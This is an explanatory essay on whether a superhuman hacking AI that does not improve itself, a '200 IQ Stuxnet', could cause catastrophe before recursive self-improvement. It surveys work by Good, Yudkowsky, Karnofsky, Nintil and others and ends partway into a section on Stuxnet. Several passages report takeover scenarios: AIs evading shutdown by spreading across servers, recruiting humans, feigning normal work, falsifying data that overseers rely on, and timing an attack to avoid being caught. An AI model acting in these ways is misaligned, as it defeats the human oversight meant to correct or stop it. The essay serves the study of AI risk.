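# Could a capable AI that does not improve itself cause a catastrophe first? The "200 IQ Stuxnet" scenario

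## What the question is and the terms it needs

The "200 IQ Stuxnet" scenario is a hypothetical disaster caused by an AI system that attacks computers far better than any human hacker can but cannot make itself smarter. The name refers to Stuxnet, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help) discovered in 2010. It reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

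Suppose someone points such a system at a program that runs on hundreds of millions of machines. The system finds a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the program's maker has a fix. It then builds what GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* calls an "elite exploit," an attack that spreads without any click from a user, runs commands with high privileges and works against widely used software. GovAI, a research institute, studied such exploits as the basis for worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The scenario also includes attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. By the end of the week, ten thousand copies of the system may be at work, each exactly as capable as the first.

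Many accounts of AI catastrophe treat it as a result of self-improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes self-improvement as a "point of no return". A system finds better algorithms for itself, becomes superintelligent within weeks, and only then attacks infrastructure worldwide, in a matter of hours. In the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario, the AI does not improve itself, and the question is whether it could still carry out such an attack, and do so sooner.

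### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 essay, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In an earlier version, Good (1962) started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that more money would buy a machine at the level of a baby, and then of a baby Newton. He proposed teaching that last machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor.

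People often quote Good's 1965 passage only up to the claim that this machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. The sentence continues with a proviso, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

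I. J. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats it as an open question about returns on investment and compares it to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement produces. If every gain leads to another half its size, a first gain of 10 units brings 5 more, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If every gain leads to a slightly larger one, growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky calls the case below 1 a "fizzle". A k just above 1 gives "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the economy and people have some chance to react. An "explosion" requires both a k well above 1 and little time between rounds of improvement.

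The speed of a feedback loop depends heavily on how long each round takes. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. An AI's rounds of self-improvement are short if it can improve by rewriting software and long if it must wait for new chip factories. So a loop of self-improvement can exist without leading to dramatic change, or can lead to it slowly.

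Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different things, and the scenario excludes them to different degrees.

The classic self-improving AI, unlike the 200 IQ Stuxnet, is a program that rewrites itself. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) calls it a "seed AI", which improves its own software or hardware and so sets off a series of ever more intelligent systems. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 primer for lay readers, illustrates the process with invented numbers. Its AI starts on January 1 at a rate of one breakthrough every nine days, each breakthrough speeds it up by a tenth, and before the end of March it is making one every second.

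A deployed agent that gains skill is harder to classify. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It can get better at a job without changing its parameters, the numbers learned in training, by keeping notes, reusing scripts that worked and storing stolen passwords. Most of this is knowledge of one victim, which doesn't make the agent better at hacking in general. Retraining a copy of its own model on a record of successful attacks would be self-improvement. A growing toolkit that every later copy inherits is a borderline case. Copying alone does not count, because it gives the system more reach but no more skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that hacking skill would let a rogue AI spread over many computers, which would make it much harder to turn off.

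The most important version in practice is a laboratory using AI to speed up its own research. The same paper argues that once a model matches a lab's best researchers, the lab can run many instances of it in parallel on the computers that trained it, and so produce the next generation sooner. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the point at which this loop no longer needs humans. More commonly, the term is used loosely for any loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, which in turn speeds up the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from May 2025, was already a small-scale example, since it improved algorithms used to train the models it runs on. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also quotes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who said at the launch of GPT-5 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", with one model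 generating training data for the next.

If "self-improvement" is used loosely to include any AI help with AI research, it has already begun, and no catastrophe can come before it. Leading models can already write and refine their own software, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, but whether these improvements will compound is an open question. The question here is whether a cyber catastrophe could come before that compounding process. A non-self-improving AI is therefore one whose abilities stay as its developers left them, even if AI did much of the work of building it. One example is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI may have helped to build it, but the copy on an attacker's computer does not get smarter by itself.

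### Narrow skill in general models

A system with superb hacking skill and no general superintelligence need not be what researchers used to call narrow AI. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) describes narrow AI as a technology that augments human capability "within bounded domains", as opposed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human intelligence as a whole. A chess engine is narrow in this sense. The models that now find software flaws and break into networks are more general because companies train them on broad data for a wide range of tasks, and hacking is one of the things they do well.

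The strong hackers turned out to be general models, probably because hacking rewards breadth. An intruder reads code in several languages, digests manuals, guesses how an administrator set up a server and writes a convincing email. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls a similar pattern with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, which beat purpose-built systems on many language tasks because broad exposure to text helped more than specialised tricks.

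A general AI can still be much better at some tasks than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the frontier of AI ability "jagged" and suggests that AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. It therefore advises governments to assess particular capabilities, such as sophisticated cyberattack and fully autonomous AI research, rather than wait for a system to cross an unspecified AGI threshold. Some companies already rate capabilities separately. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written by Bilge and Miotti (2026) for the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that one of its AIs had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework.

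Attacking software and improving AI both depend on programming, so a model that is brilliant at the first is unlikely to be useless at the second. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a lesser worry than Anthropic's plan to use the same model to build the next one, and then the next. In the realistic form of the scenario, the model could help with AI research, but either the attackers using it have no use for that help, or the help does not (or does not yet) lead to runaway self-improvement.

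### What "200 IQ" can and cannot mean

An IQ score shows how a person's test performance compares with other people's. Test-makers give the test to a large sample, set the average score at 100 and, on most modern tests, set one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. A score of 200 would be almost seven standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would score that high, so no sample of humans could calibrate the score. For machines, there is also no agreed population from which to calculate an average.

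The *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much such numbers depend on the scale chosen. To explain slow progress in AI, it imagines a scale with rats at 10, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200, and warns that IQ does not work this way. A few paragraphs later it redraws the scale on evolutionary grounds, putting Einstein at 100, two points above the average human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a gap G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems and C_control is society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. It calls G "conceptual shorthand" because neither quantity has an agreed measure on a single scale.

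"200 IQ" is also shorthand. It can mean that a system is much better than the best human attackers, which evaluators can test by measuring how many unknown flaws it finds in widely used software and at what cost, whether it can link several flaws into a path from the open internet to a control system, how long it goes unnoticed, and how often it needs a person's help. A system might be excellent at finding flaws but mediocre at avoiding detection. The label does not imply good judgment, an understanding of how a power company works, or skill at designing AI.

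### Three scales of harm

"Catastrophe" covers an enormous range, and harm is one of the four premises the argument needs (the others are skill, reach and order).

California's Senate Bill 53 sets the lowest bar for a catastrophe that comes with exact figures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The threshold, as given in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. An earlier draft set the first figure at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and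 material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in one of a few listed ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

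An attack in which a human hacker closely supervises the model falls outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it does. The law covers only models with "generality of output" that were trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover a purpose-built hacking program. Either of the two figures is enough, so an attack that hurts nobody can still qualify by reaching the dollar threshold.

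A global catastrophe is far more severe than this. It means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of essential services, and the literature has no agreed number for it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) uses the jurist Richard Posner's definition, events of low or unknown probability that would "inflict enormous losses often having a large non-monetary component". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* declines to define a major global catastrophe, on the grounds that doing so raises a thorny moral question. The vagueness is understandable, but it lets a writer move from a billion-dollar outage to the end of civilisation without acknowledging the change in scale.

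Existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: every human is dead; people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation; or people survive, perhaps in comfort, with no realistic way to regain influence over where civilisation goes. They insist that extinction needs a separate argument. Human populations live far apart in differing circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Showing that a cyberattack could black out a continent is therefore not enough to show that it could end humanity, which would also require explaining why recovery would fail everywhere.

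Which kind of AI causes a catastrophe first also depends on how large a catastrophe has to be to count. Stories of runaway self-improvement usually end in an existential catastrophe. If a hacking AI that doesn't improve itself causes $1 billion of damage next year, it will have reached California's threshold before a runaway AI did, but we still won't know which would cause a larger catastrophe first.

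### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "200 IQ Stuxnet" has no known author or first publication, but the idea behind it is older than current AI. *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, a 2013 article from the science and science-fiction site io9 (now hosted by Gizmodo), argued that the dangerous period would begin before machines started to improve themselves. It warned that weak, narrow AI could knock out the electric grid, damage nuclear plants or cause a global economic collapse. Its evidence was mostly about speed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 9% in about five minutes, a fall that trading algorithms made worse, and recovered more than half of the loss within 20 minutes. The article called Stuxnet "a pale shadow of things to come" and gave the 2040s, "if not sooner", as the time when infrastructure would be connected enough for a real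 disaster.

The io9 article and the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario make the same claim about which catastrophe comes first, but they differ on what goes wrong. The article described the narrow systems of 2013 as dangerous because they were powerful and stupid, and gave the example of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. A 200 IQ Stuxnet, by contrast, would be dangerous because it is good at its job. The article also predicted that the disaster it described would be containable, if "just barely", which puts it below the existential scale. *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI short of AGI, describes a more severe outcome, in which a hacking system that nobody can detect or remove could topple governments and give its operator lasting global supremacy.

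*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post from April 2023, makes a different claim from the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario, although its title suggests it is the direct source. It answers sceptics who found it inconceivable that software could end the human race by arguing that drones, cyberweapons, engineered viruses and robots would be enough, without any exotic technology. But the AI using these weapons is a superhuman AGI with its own plans. It gains control of the company that hosts it, hacks rival laboratories to install copies of itself, and feeds them all a stream of advances until robots run the economy. The post uses Stuxnet mainly as an example of deception, because the worm showed false readings to the technicians at Natanz. It closes with a warning about systems that can copy themselves and "upgrade their cognition". The AI's intelligence can therefore grow in the post, whereas the 200 IQ Stuxnet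 scenario holds it fixed. One commenter addressed this difference, arguing that without runaway growth in intelligence, an AI would have to be well above human level to be dangerous just by existing.

Flatley (2026) returned to the contrast in *Stuxnet Versus Skynet*, writing that an AI apocalypse may need no "conscious" machines, only supercharged versions of the worm that struck Iran. Accounts of self-improvement do not depend on consciousness either. The security specialist Bruce Schneier comes closer to the claim that an AI that does not improve itself could cause a catastrophe first. In a keynote at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026, which became *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), he said that the trends in AI hacking "don't require a major breakthrough in AI" and had already begun. He distinguishes people who hack AI systems, people who hack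 with AI, and AIs that hack on their own without any malice, and considers the last of these potentially the most destabilising.

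## The argument that catastrophe needs no self-improvement, and the replies

*Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, a short forum post, describes an AI that beats humans at computer security but lacks general intelligence. Its example is a virus that reads the programs on a computer, analyzes how they handle input from the internet and finds a way to make them run code of its choosing. The post asks how much smarter than past viruses this one would have to be to threaten the world as much as a planet-wide electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics.

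Four premises support the argument that an AI that does not improve itself could cause a catastrophe before one that does. The skill premise is that an AI can become good enough at attacking computers without improving itself. The reach premise is that it can act on a large enough scale before anyone stops it. The harm premise is that the result is a global catastrophe, not just an expensive disruption. The order premise is that all this happens before recursive self-improvement takes hold.

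The skill, reach and harm premises are enough to show that a catastrophe does not require self-improvement, because one believable route establishes that it is possible. Showing that the cyber catastrophe comes first also requires the order premise. Similarly, a house can burn down without an earthquake, but whether it burns down before the next earthquake depends on how common fires and earthquakes are in that town. Most writers who argue that AI could be catastrophic without self-improvement defend skill, reach and harm, and say much less about order.

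### The least capable AI that could do it

One argument for the order premise draws on human evolution. Humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilisation, because greater intelligence is harder to evolve and the first species intelligent enough to build one did so before a smarter species evolved. If AI developers also build weaker systems before stronger ones, the first AI able to destroy humanity will be only slightly more capable than it needs to be. A superintelligence far beyond human understanding would then arrive too late to cause the catastrophe.

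The threshold also falls as people hand over more control to software. An AI that has to break into a power grid needs more skill than one that already runs it. The trading algorithms that worsened the 2010 flash crash were simple programs, and they did their damage through access their owners had given them.

The argument assumes that AI improves in small steps, but developers often take large ones. Nobody trained a model 90% as big as OpenAI's GPT-3 before training GPT-3. Training runs are expensive, and a company learns more from doubling the size of its model than from adding 1%. If each generation were twice as capable as the last on some agreed scale, the first to cross the threshold could be anywhere from barely over it to almost twice as capable as necessary.

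A more serious problem is that the AI story has two thresholds instead of the evolutionary story's one, because an AI may become able to improve itself before it can kill everyone. An AI with access to its own code needs about the ability of a good AI researcher to find and increase the setting for its network's size. Killing everyone takes more ability, since even very clever people have no idea how to do it alone. An AI that became steadily more capable would therefore be improving itself by the time it could cause extinction. Similarly, a nuclear pile soon gives off many times a lethal dose of radiation when k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, has only just passed 1.

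An AI that planned ahead would also have a reason to wait. Suppose it could destroy humanity now, with a 1% chance that someone would catch it and shut it down. If another week of self-improvement would cut that chance to one in a million, it would do better to spend the week improving.

This reply is strong if the catastrophe in question is extinction, but much weaker if it is something smaller. Human hackers forced an American oil pipeline to stop in 2021, and they didn't need to be able to design a better AI to do it. An AI that knows how to make a model larger may also lack the means to do so. Changing the setting takes a moment, but training the larger network may take a data centre, which an attacker running a downloaded model on a few rented machines doesn't have. Self-improvement might also stall, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", after making an AI dangerous but before making it superintelligent.

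AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argued that whether an AI takeover or an intelligence explosion comes first depends on which of two skills passes the human level first. An intelligence explosion starts once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating better AI. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to take over the world, once it is sufficiently better than humanity at bringing about the outcomes it aims for. If machines turn out to be better at taking over the world than at programming AI, the takeover comes first. The post credits Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, with the observation that many arguments for existential risk don't rely on an intelligence explosion.

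AlexMennen argued only that a catastrophe could plausibly come before an intelligence explosion. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, so there was no strong reason to be confident that an AI would find taking over the world harder than starting an intelligence explosion. In 2017 AI could not yet program AI well, so that task might have been exceptionally hard for machines. This looks less likely now that AI does part of the research at leading laboratories.

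The post also suggests that an AI able to build a better AI might decline to because it would face its own version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends. If, like humans and most AI systems, it had no explicit description of its own preferences, it might be unable to pass them on to a more intelligent successor. But this reason applies only to the AI. A company can train the next model regardless of what the current one prefers, so companies could still bring about recursive self-improvement even if every model refused to start it.

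### Scenarios that leave self-improvement out

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes that there is no recursive self-improvement, that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, and that AI can manipulate people no better than the most skilled con artist. It makes these assumptions because many people dismiss AI risk on the grounds that the usual scenarios depend on things that sound like science fiction. The system can improve a little, but it starts close to the best it will ever be. It has three advantages over people: speed, a perfect memory that begins with all public data, and better planning. The essay also gives it the goal of making Earth uninhabitable and assumes that safety research has failed, in order to examine what such a system could do rather than whether anyone would build it.

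To show how powerful those advantages are, Nintil imagines a "Google Borg", in which Google's more than 100,000 employees can share thoughts instantly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than normal. Nintil judges that this group could threaten humanity's existence given enough time. In one of the essay's sketches, an AI uses a stolen identity to set up a company online. It poses as the founder, a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, and hires a chief of staff whom it never meets in person. It then has the company build robots until its factory can run without people.

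Nintil is more sceptical about the idea that an AI would spread by copying itself across the internet. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A more capable system would probably be larger still, so it could copy itself only into large data centres. It could use hijacked personal computers to run small specialised programs, as botnet operators do, but its core would remain in a few places where people could shut it down.

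Reviewers of the essay thought this too reassuring. One pointed to a simulation in which training models of GPT-3's size and larger over the internet took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. In the slowest case, the machines were in eight cities on three continents. Others mentioned techniques for making models smaller. Nintil conceded that the argument would fail if capable models could run on unprotected servers without specialised chips. The reach premise therefore depends partly on how small a model can be and still hack well, which researchers can test.

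The system in the essay, a Google whose employees share their thoughts, is much more capable than a 200 IQ Stuxnet. It would include some of the world's best AI researchers, so it would have every skill that self-improvement requires. It doesn't improve itself only because Nintil assumes there is little left to improve. The essay makes a good case that a catastrophe does not require self-improvement, but it offers no support for the claim that the catastrophe would come first.

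Holden Karnofsky relies on numbers instead of genius. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, he assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky's illustrative figures are 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy:

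10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be about 30 million.

Karnofsky argues that unplugging the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could recruit people to rent other servers for them or make it look as if they were still doing their owner's work. He made the same general case in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a podcast interview with a chapter on an "AI population explosion". His blog post assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity and leaves the reasons for later posts.

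Karnofsky's scenario does include some self-improvement. His AIs research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that more copies can run on the same hardware and do more research. This feedback loop makes the AIs more numerous without necessarily making any of them smarter. But with hundreds of millions of AIs as able as highly paid scientists and engineers, it would be strange if none of them worked on building a better AI. His argument shows that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, but not that it could do so before self-improvement began.

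Karnofsky's arithmetic matters mainly for how widely a hacking system could attack. A laboratory or government that had just trained an expert hacking system would own enough computers to run a huge number of copies, but a criminal who had stolen the model would need to find computers elsewhere, perhaps by hijacking them.

The closest match to the 200 IQ Stuxnet is in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The paper sorts several dozen disasters by the stage AI has reached when each occurs. The stages are narrow AI, which does not improve itself; young AI, which is slightly more capable than humans, already improving itself and fighting for its survival; and mature AI, which has taken over the world. The paper counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe.

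Turchin and Denkenberger place "Stuxnet-style viruses" in the narrow stage. Such a virus could not improve itself, but it might be superhuman at finding software flaws or writing deceptive emails, and it could adapt to many kinds of hardware. It could become a global risk if the hardware it affects is spread across the world, or if it affects a few systems that can act across the world, such as nuclear weapons. Civilian infrastructure is vulnerable because power generation, transport and food production increasingly cannot run without computers. A long enough failure could leave people without food, heating and medicine, and dams and nuclear plants become dangerous when nobody maintains them.

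Turchin and Denkenberger also write that a virus affecting only one type of target, such as cars or home electronics, would not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at about the same time, or one able to affect almost all computers, and someone would probably have to design them to do as much damage as possible. They conclude that an AI could gain a strategic advantage without improving itself, but that the advantage would not be overwhelming and might require a physical war.

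They estimate that the danger from AI will peak after the first self-improving system appears and before any AI takes control of the world. This estimate still allows for a less likely disaster before self-improvement begins. They also expect the threat from narrow viruses to grow if superintelligence is delayed, because dangerous hardware will have more time to spread.

One of their examples shows that even malware can blur the line between a fixed system and an improving one. They imagine ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that uses the payments to hire people to add capabilities to it. It would keep improving even if it could not write code itself.

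### Dependence on humans

AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. AI Impacts, a research group, considers the idea that a hostile AI might make everyone on Earth drop dead in the same second. It argues that in a society like today's, "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI. Parts in power plants would break, with nobody to replace them. The chips that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

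A sufficiently capable AI might be able to do all this work itself. But unless it practised first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could try to force or persuade the engineers to help, but it would need the cooperation of many specialists in different countries. An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that this would suggest it had no long-term goals, in which case it would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. Still, some humans commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts does not rule out an AI doing the equivalent.

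The reply may exaggerate how much infrastructure an AI would have to maintain. In one thought experiment, every human has died, but one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots scavenge chips and solar cells, which let the AI run more copies of itself, and they build more robots from spare parts, which speeds up the work. The AI would not need the electric grid or a new chip factory for years. But it would need robots that are good enough at repairs, and people disagree sharply about whether those will exist soon.

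Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her estimate of when this will happen is decades earlier than that of Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars. In January 2026 Cotra thought it might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

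Cotra believes that the main problem with humanoid robots is their poor brains, which better AI would fix. Lee worries more about their bodies. A robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out can't replace a person who can work for decades. He cites Starship, a company whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere, but had not done so six years later. Lee also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable.

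Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing the last human, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". She adds that they might be able to take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for physical work. Lee accepts a version of this. He thinks that a decade or more before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving orders to people wearing cameras and earpieces, although he hopes they would refuse. Conquerors have seldom needed to kill an entire population. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered.

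Independence from humans is also one of four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction, according to Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists the others as an objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing. His team studied nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and found extinction very hard to achieve, but not impossible. It concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to keep hunting for isolated communities after society had collapsed. Extraordinary skill at hacking would directly meet only one of the four requirements,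 control over physical systems, and only for systems that a computer network can reach.

Dependence on humans is therefore a strong reply to the claim that a hacking AI could cause extinction, at least if the AI plans for its own future, but a weak reply to the claim that it could cause a catastrophe. If a government directs the attack, the people in charge can supply the goals and planning that the software lacks, and they need only their own country's power grid to keep working. An AI acting alone could black out one continent while running on servers in another. It might also misjudge how far its attack would spread and destroy something it depended on.

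### The response to a first disaster

If a cyberattack left most people alive, they could respond to it. Software companies could fix the flaws it exploited, operators could disconnect pumps and power stations from the internet, and governments could restrict the kind of AI responsible. Turchin and Denkenberger think antivirus companies may be able to prepare if AI viruses appear gradually, and that people could turn off the most vulnerable systems. They are much less hopeful about a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack.

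AlexMennen likewise considers containment more useful against an AI that has not gone through an intelligence explosion. Its lead over humans would be smaller, so its attempts to gain power would be more likely to fail. It would also gain power more slowly, so several AIs would probably reach a similar level, with none dominating the others. People might then be able to use some AIs against the rest, although a world with many powerful AIs has its own dangers.

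All this is a good reason to doubt that a first cyber catastrophe would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control. It doesn't make the first catastrophe much less likely, because the response would begin only after the harm had started. Smaller incidents might provoke a response sooner, but only if people took them as warnings. Karnofsky would expect some warning signs of an AI takeover, but he doubts that they would be enough to prevent it, and points out that in revolutions discontent can turn into fighting very quickly. His comparison is about AIs that coordinate and wait for an opportunity, so it applies less to a worm released by a criminal group, which might attack as soon as it worked.

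Responding to a disaster caused by AI would probably be easier now than after AI had taken over more of the economy. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a fully automated economy that people can no longer understand without help from AI, and the AI falsifies the information that human experts use to monitor it. If a disaster came before that point, engineers could still go to the plant and look at the machinery.

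Surviving an AI-driven cyberattack might not prepare people for a self-improving AI. Faster repairs and disconnected control systems would help against hacking, but they would not make a superintelligent AI share human values. Governments would delay self-improvement if they reacted to a serious cyberattack by restricting AI research, but they would bring it closer if they raced to build stronger AI for defence.

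### The order premise as two competing risks

Statisticians speak of competing risks when either of two events could happen first, as when a patient might die of cancer or of heart disease. The same mathematics applies to a cyber catastrophe and the start of recursive self-improvement. Suppose the rate is 2% a year for a catastrophe caused by a non-self-improving AI and 20% a year for recursive self-improvement. Nobody has measured either rate, and these numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

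The combined rate is 22% a year, of which the cyber catastrophe accounts for 2 percentage points. The chance that it comes first is its share of the total:

P(catastrophe first) = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.02 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 9%

This figure has no time limit. To find the chance that the catastrophe comes first and also happens within five years, multiply its share by the chance that at least one of the two events has happened by then:

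P(catastrophe first, within 5 years) = (0.02 ÷ 0.22) × (1 − e^(−0.22 × 5)) ≈ 0.091 × 0.667 ≈ 6%

There is about a 61% chance that self-improvement comes first within the five years, and a 33% chance that neither event happens in that time.

The premises about skill, reach and harm all bear on the 2% rate, which is zero if any of them is false. The 20% rate matters only for the premise about order. Without a competing risk, a rate of 2% a year would give a 9.5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Requiring the catastrophe to happen before self-improvement lowers that chance to 6%. A person could therefore consistently believe that a cyber catastrophe is a serious danger and that it is unlikely to come first.

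Different invented rates give very different answers.

| Yearly rate of cyber catastrophe | Yearly rate of self-improvement | Chance that catastrophe comes first | Chance that it comes first within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

If self-improvement arrives more slowly, at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that the catastrophe eventually comes first triples, but the chance within five years rises only from 6% to 8%. The definition of harm can matter just as much. Someone who counts every attack that causes $1 billion of damage might choose a catastrophe rate of 10% or higher, while someone who counts only existential catastrophes might choose 0.1% or lower.

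A head start for hacking also matters. Suppose AI is already good enough at hacking for the 2% rate to apply, but self-improvement is impossible for the next three years and has a rate of 20% a year after that. The chance that the cyber catastrophe comes first rises from 9% to about 14%. The length of the head start depends on how much earlier AI becomes good at attacking computers than at designing AI, which is AlexMennen's question.

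The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant and that the two risks are independent, so that progress towards one is no evidence of progress towards the other. Neither assumption is realistic, because both risks grow with skill at coding. If better coding doubled both rates, to 4% and 40%, the chance that the catastrophe came first would still be 9%, because the ratio between the rates would be the same. The chance that it came first within five years would rise from 6% to 8%, because both events would tend to happen sooner.

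The 9% would change only if better coding affected one risk more than the other. It could increase the cyber risk more, because AI research also needs chips and time-consuming experiments. Or it could increase the self-improvement risk more, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

The connection between the risks also weakens the argument for the order premise that a cyber catastrophe will have plenty of time to happen first if self-improvement takes decades. One reason self-improvement might take that long is that AI stops getting much better at coding. In that case AI would also stop getting much better at hacking, and the yearly risk of a cyber catastrophe would be lower than if progress had continued.

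## Stuxnet: what it did and what it took to build

Stuxnet damaged gas centrifuges that its makers could not reach over the internet. The enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of them to spin uranium gas at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides an attack of this kind into three layers. Ordinary computers carry the malware, industrial controllers (small computers that run valves and motors) operate the equipment in a harmful way, and the equipment breaks because of a physical weakness. At Natanz, the weakness was the centrifuges' fragile rotors. An attacker who has mastered only the first layer may get a worm into the plant without damaging any equipment.

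Langner, a consultant on the security of control systems, worked from the code and from footage of the plant on Iranian television. He suspects American government agencies, and points out that several senior officials willingly discussed the operation with David Sanger of the New York Times, who reported on it in June 2012. The other main account, by the security company Symantec, concentrates on the code and how it spread.

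### How the worm got in

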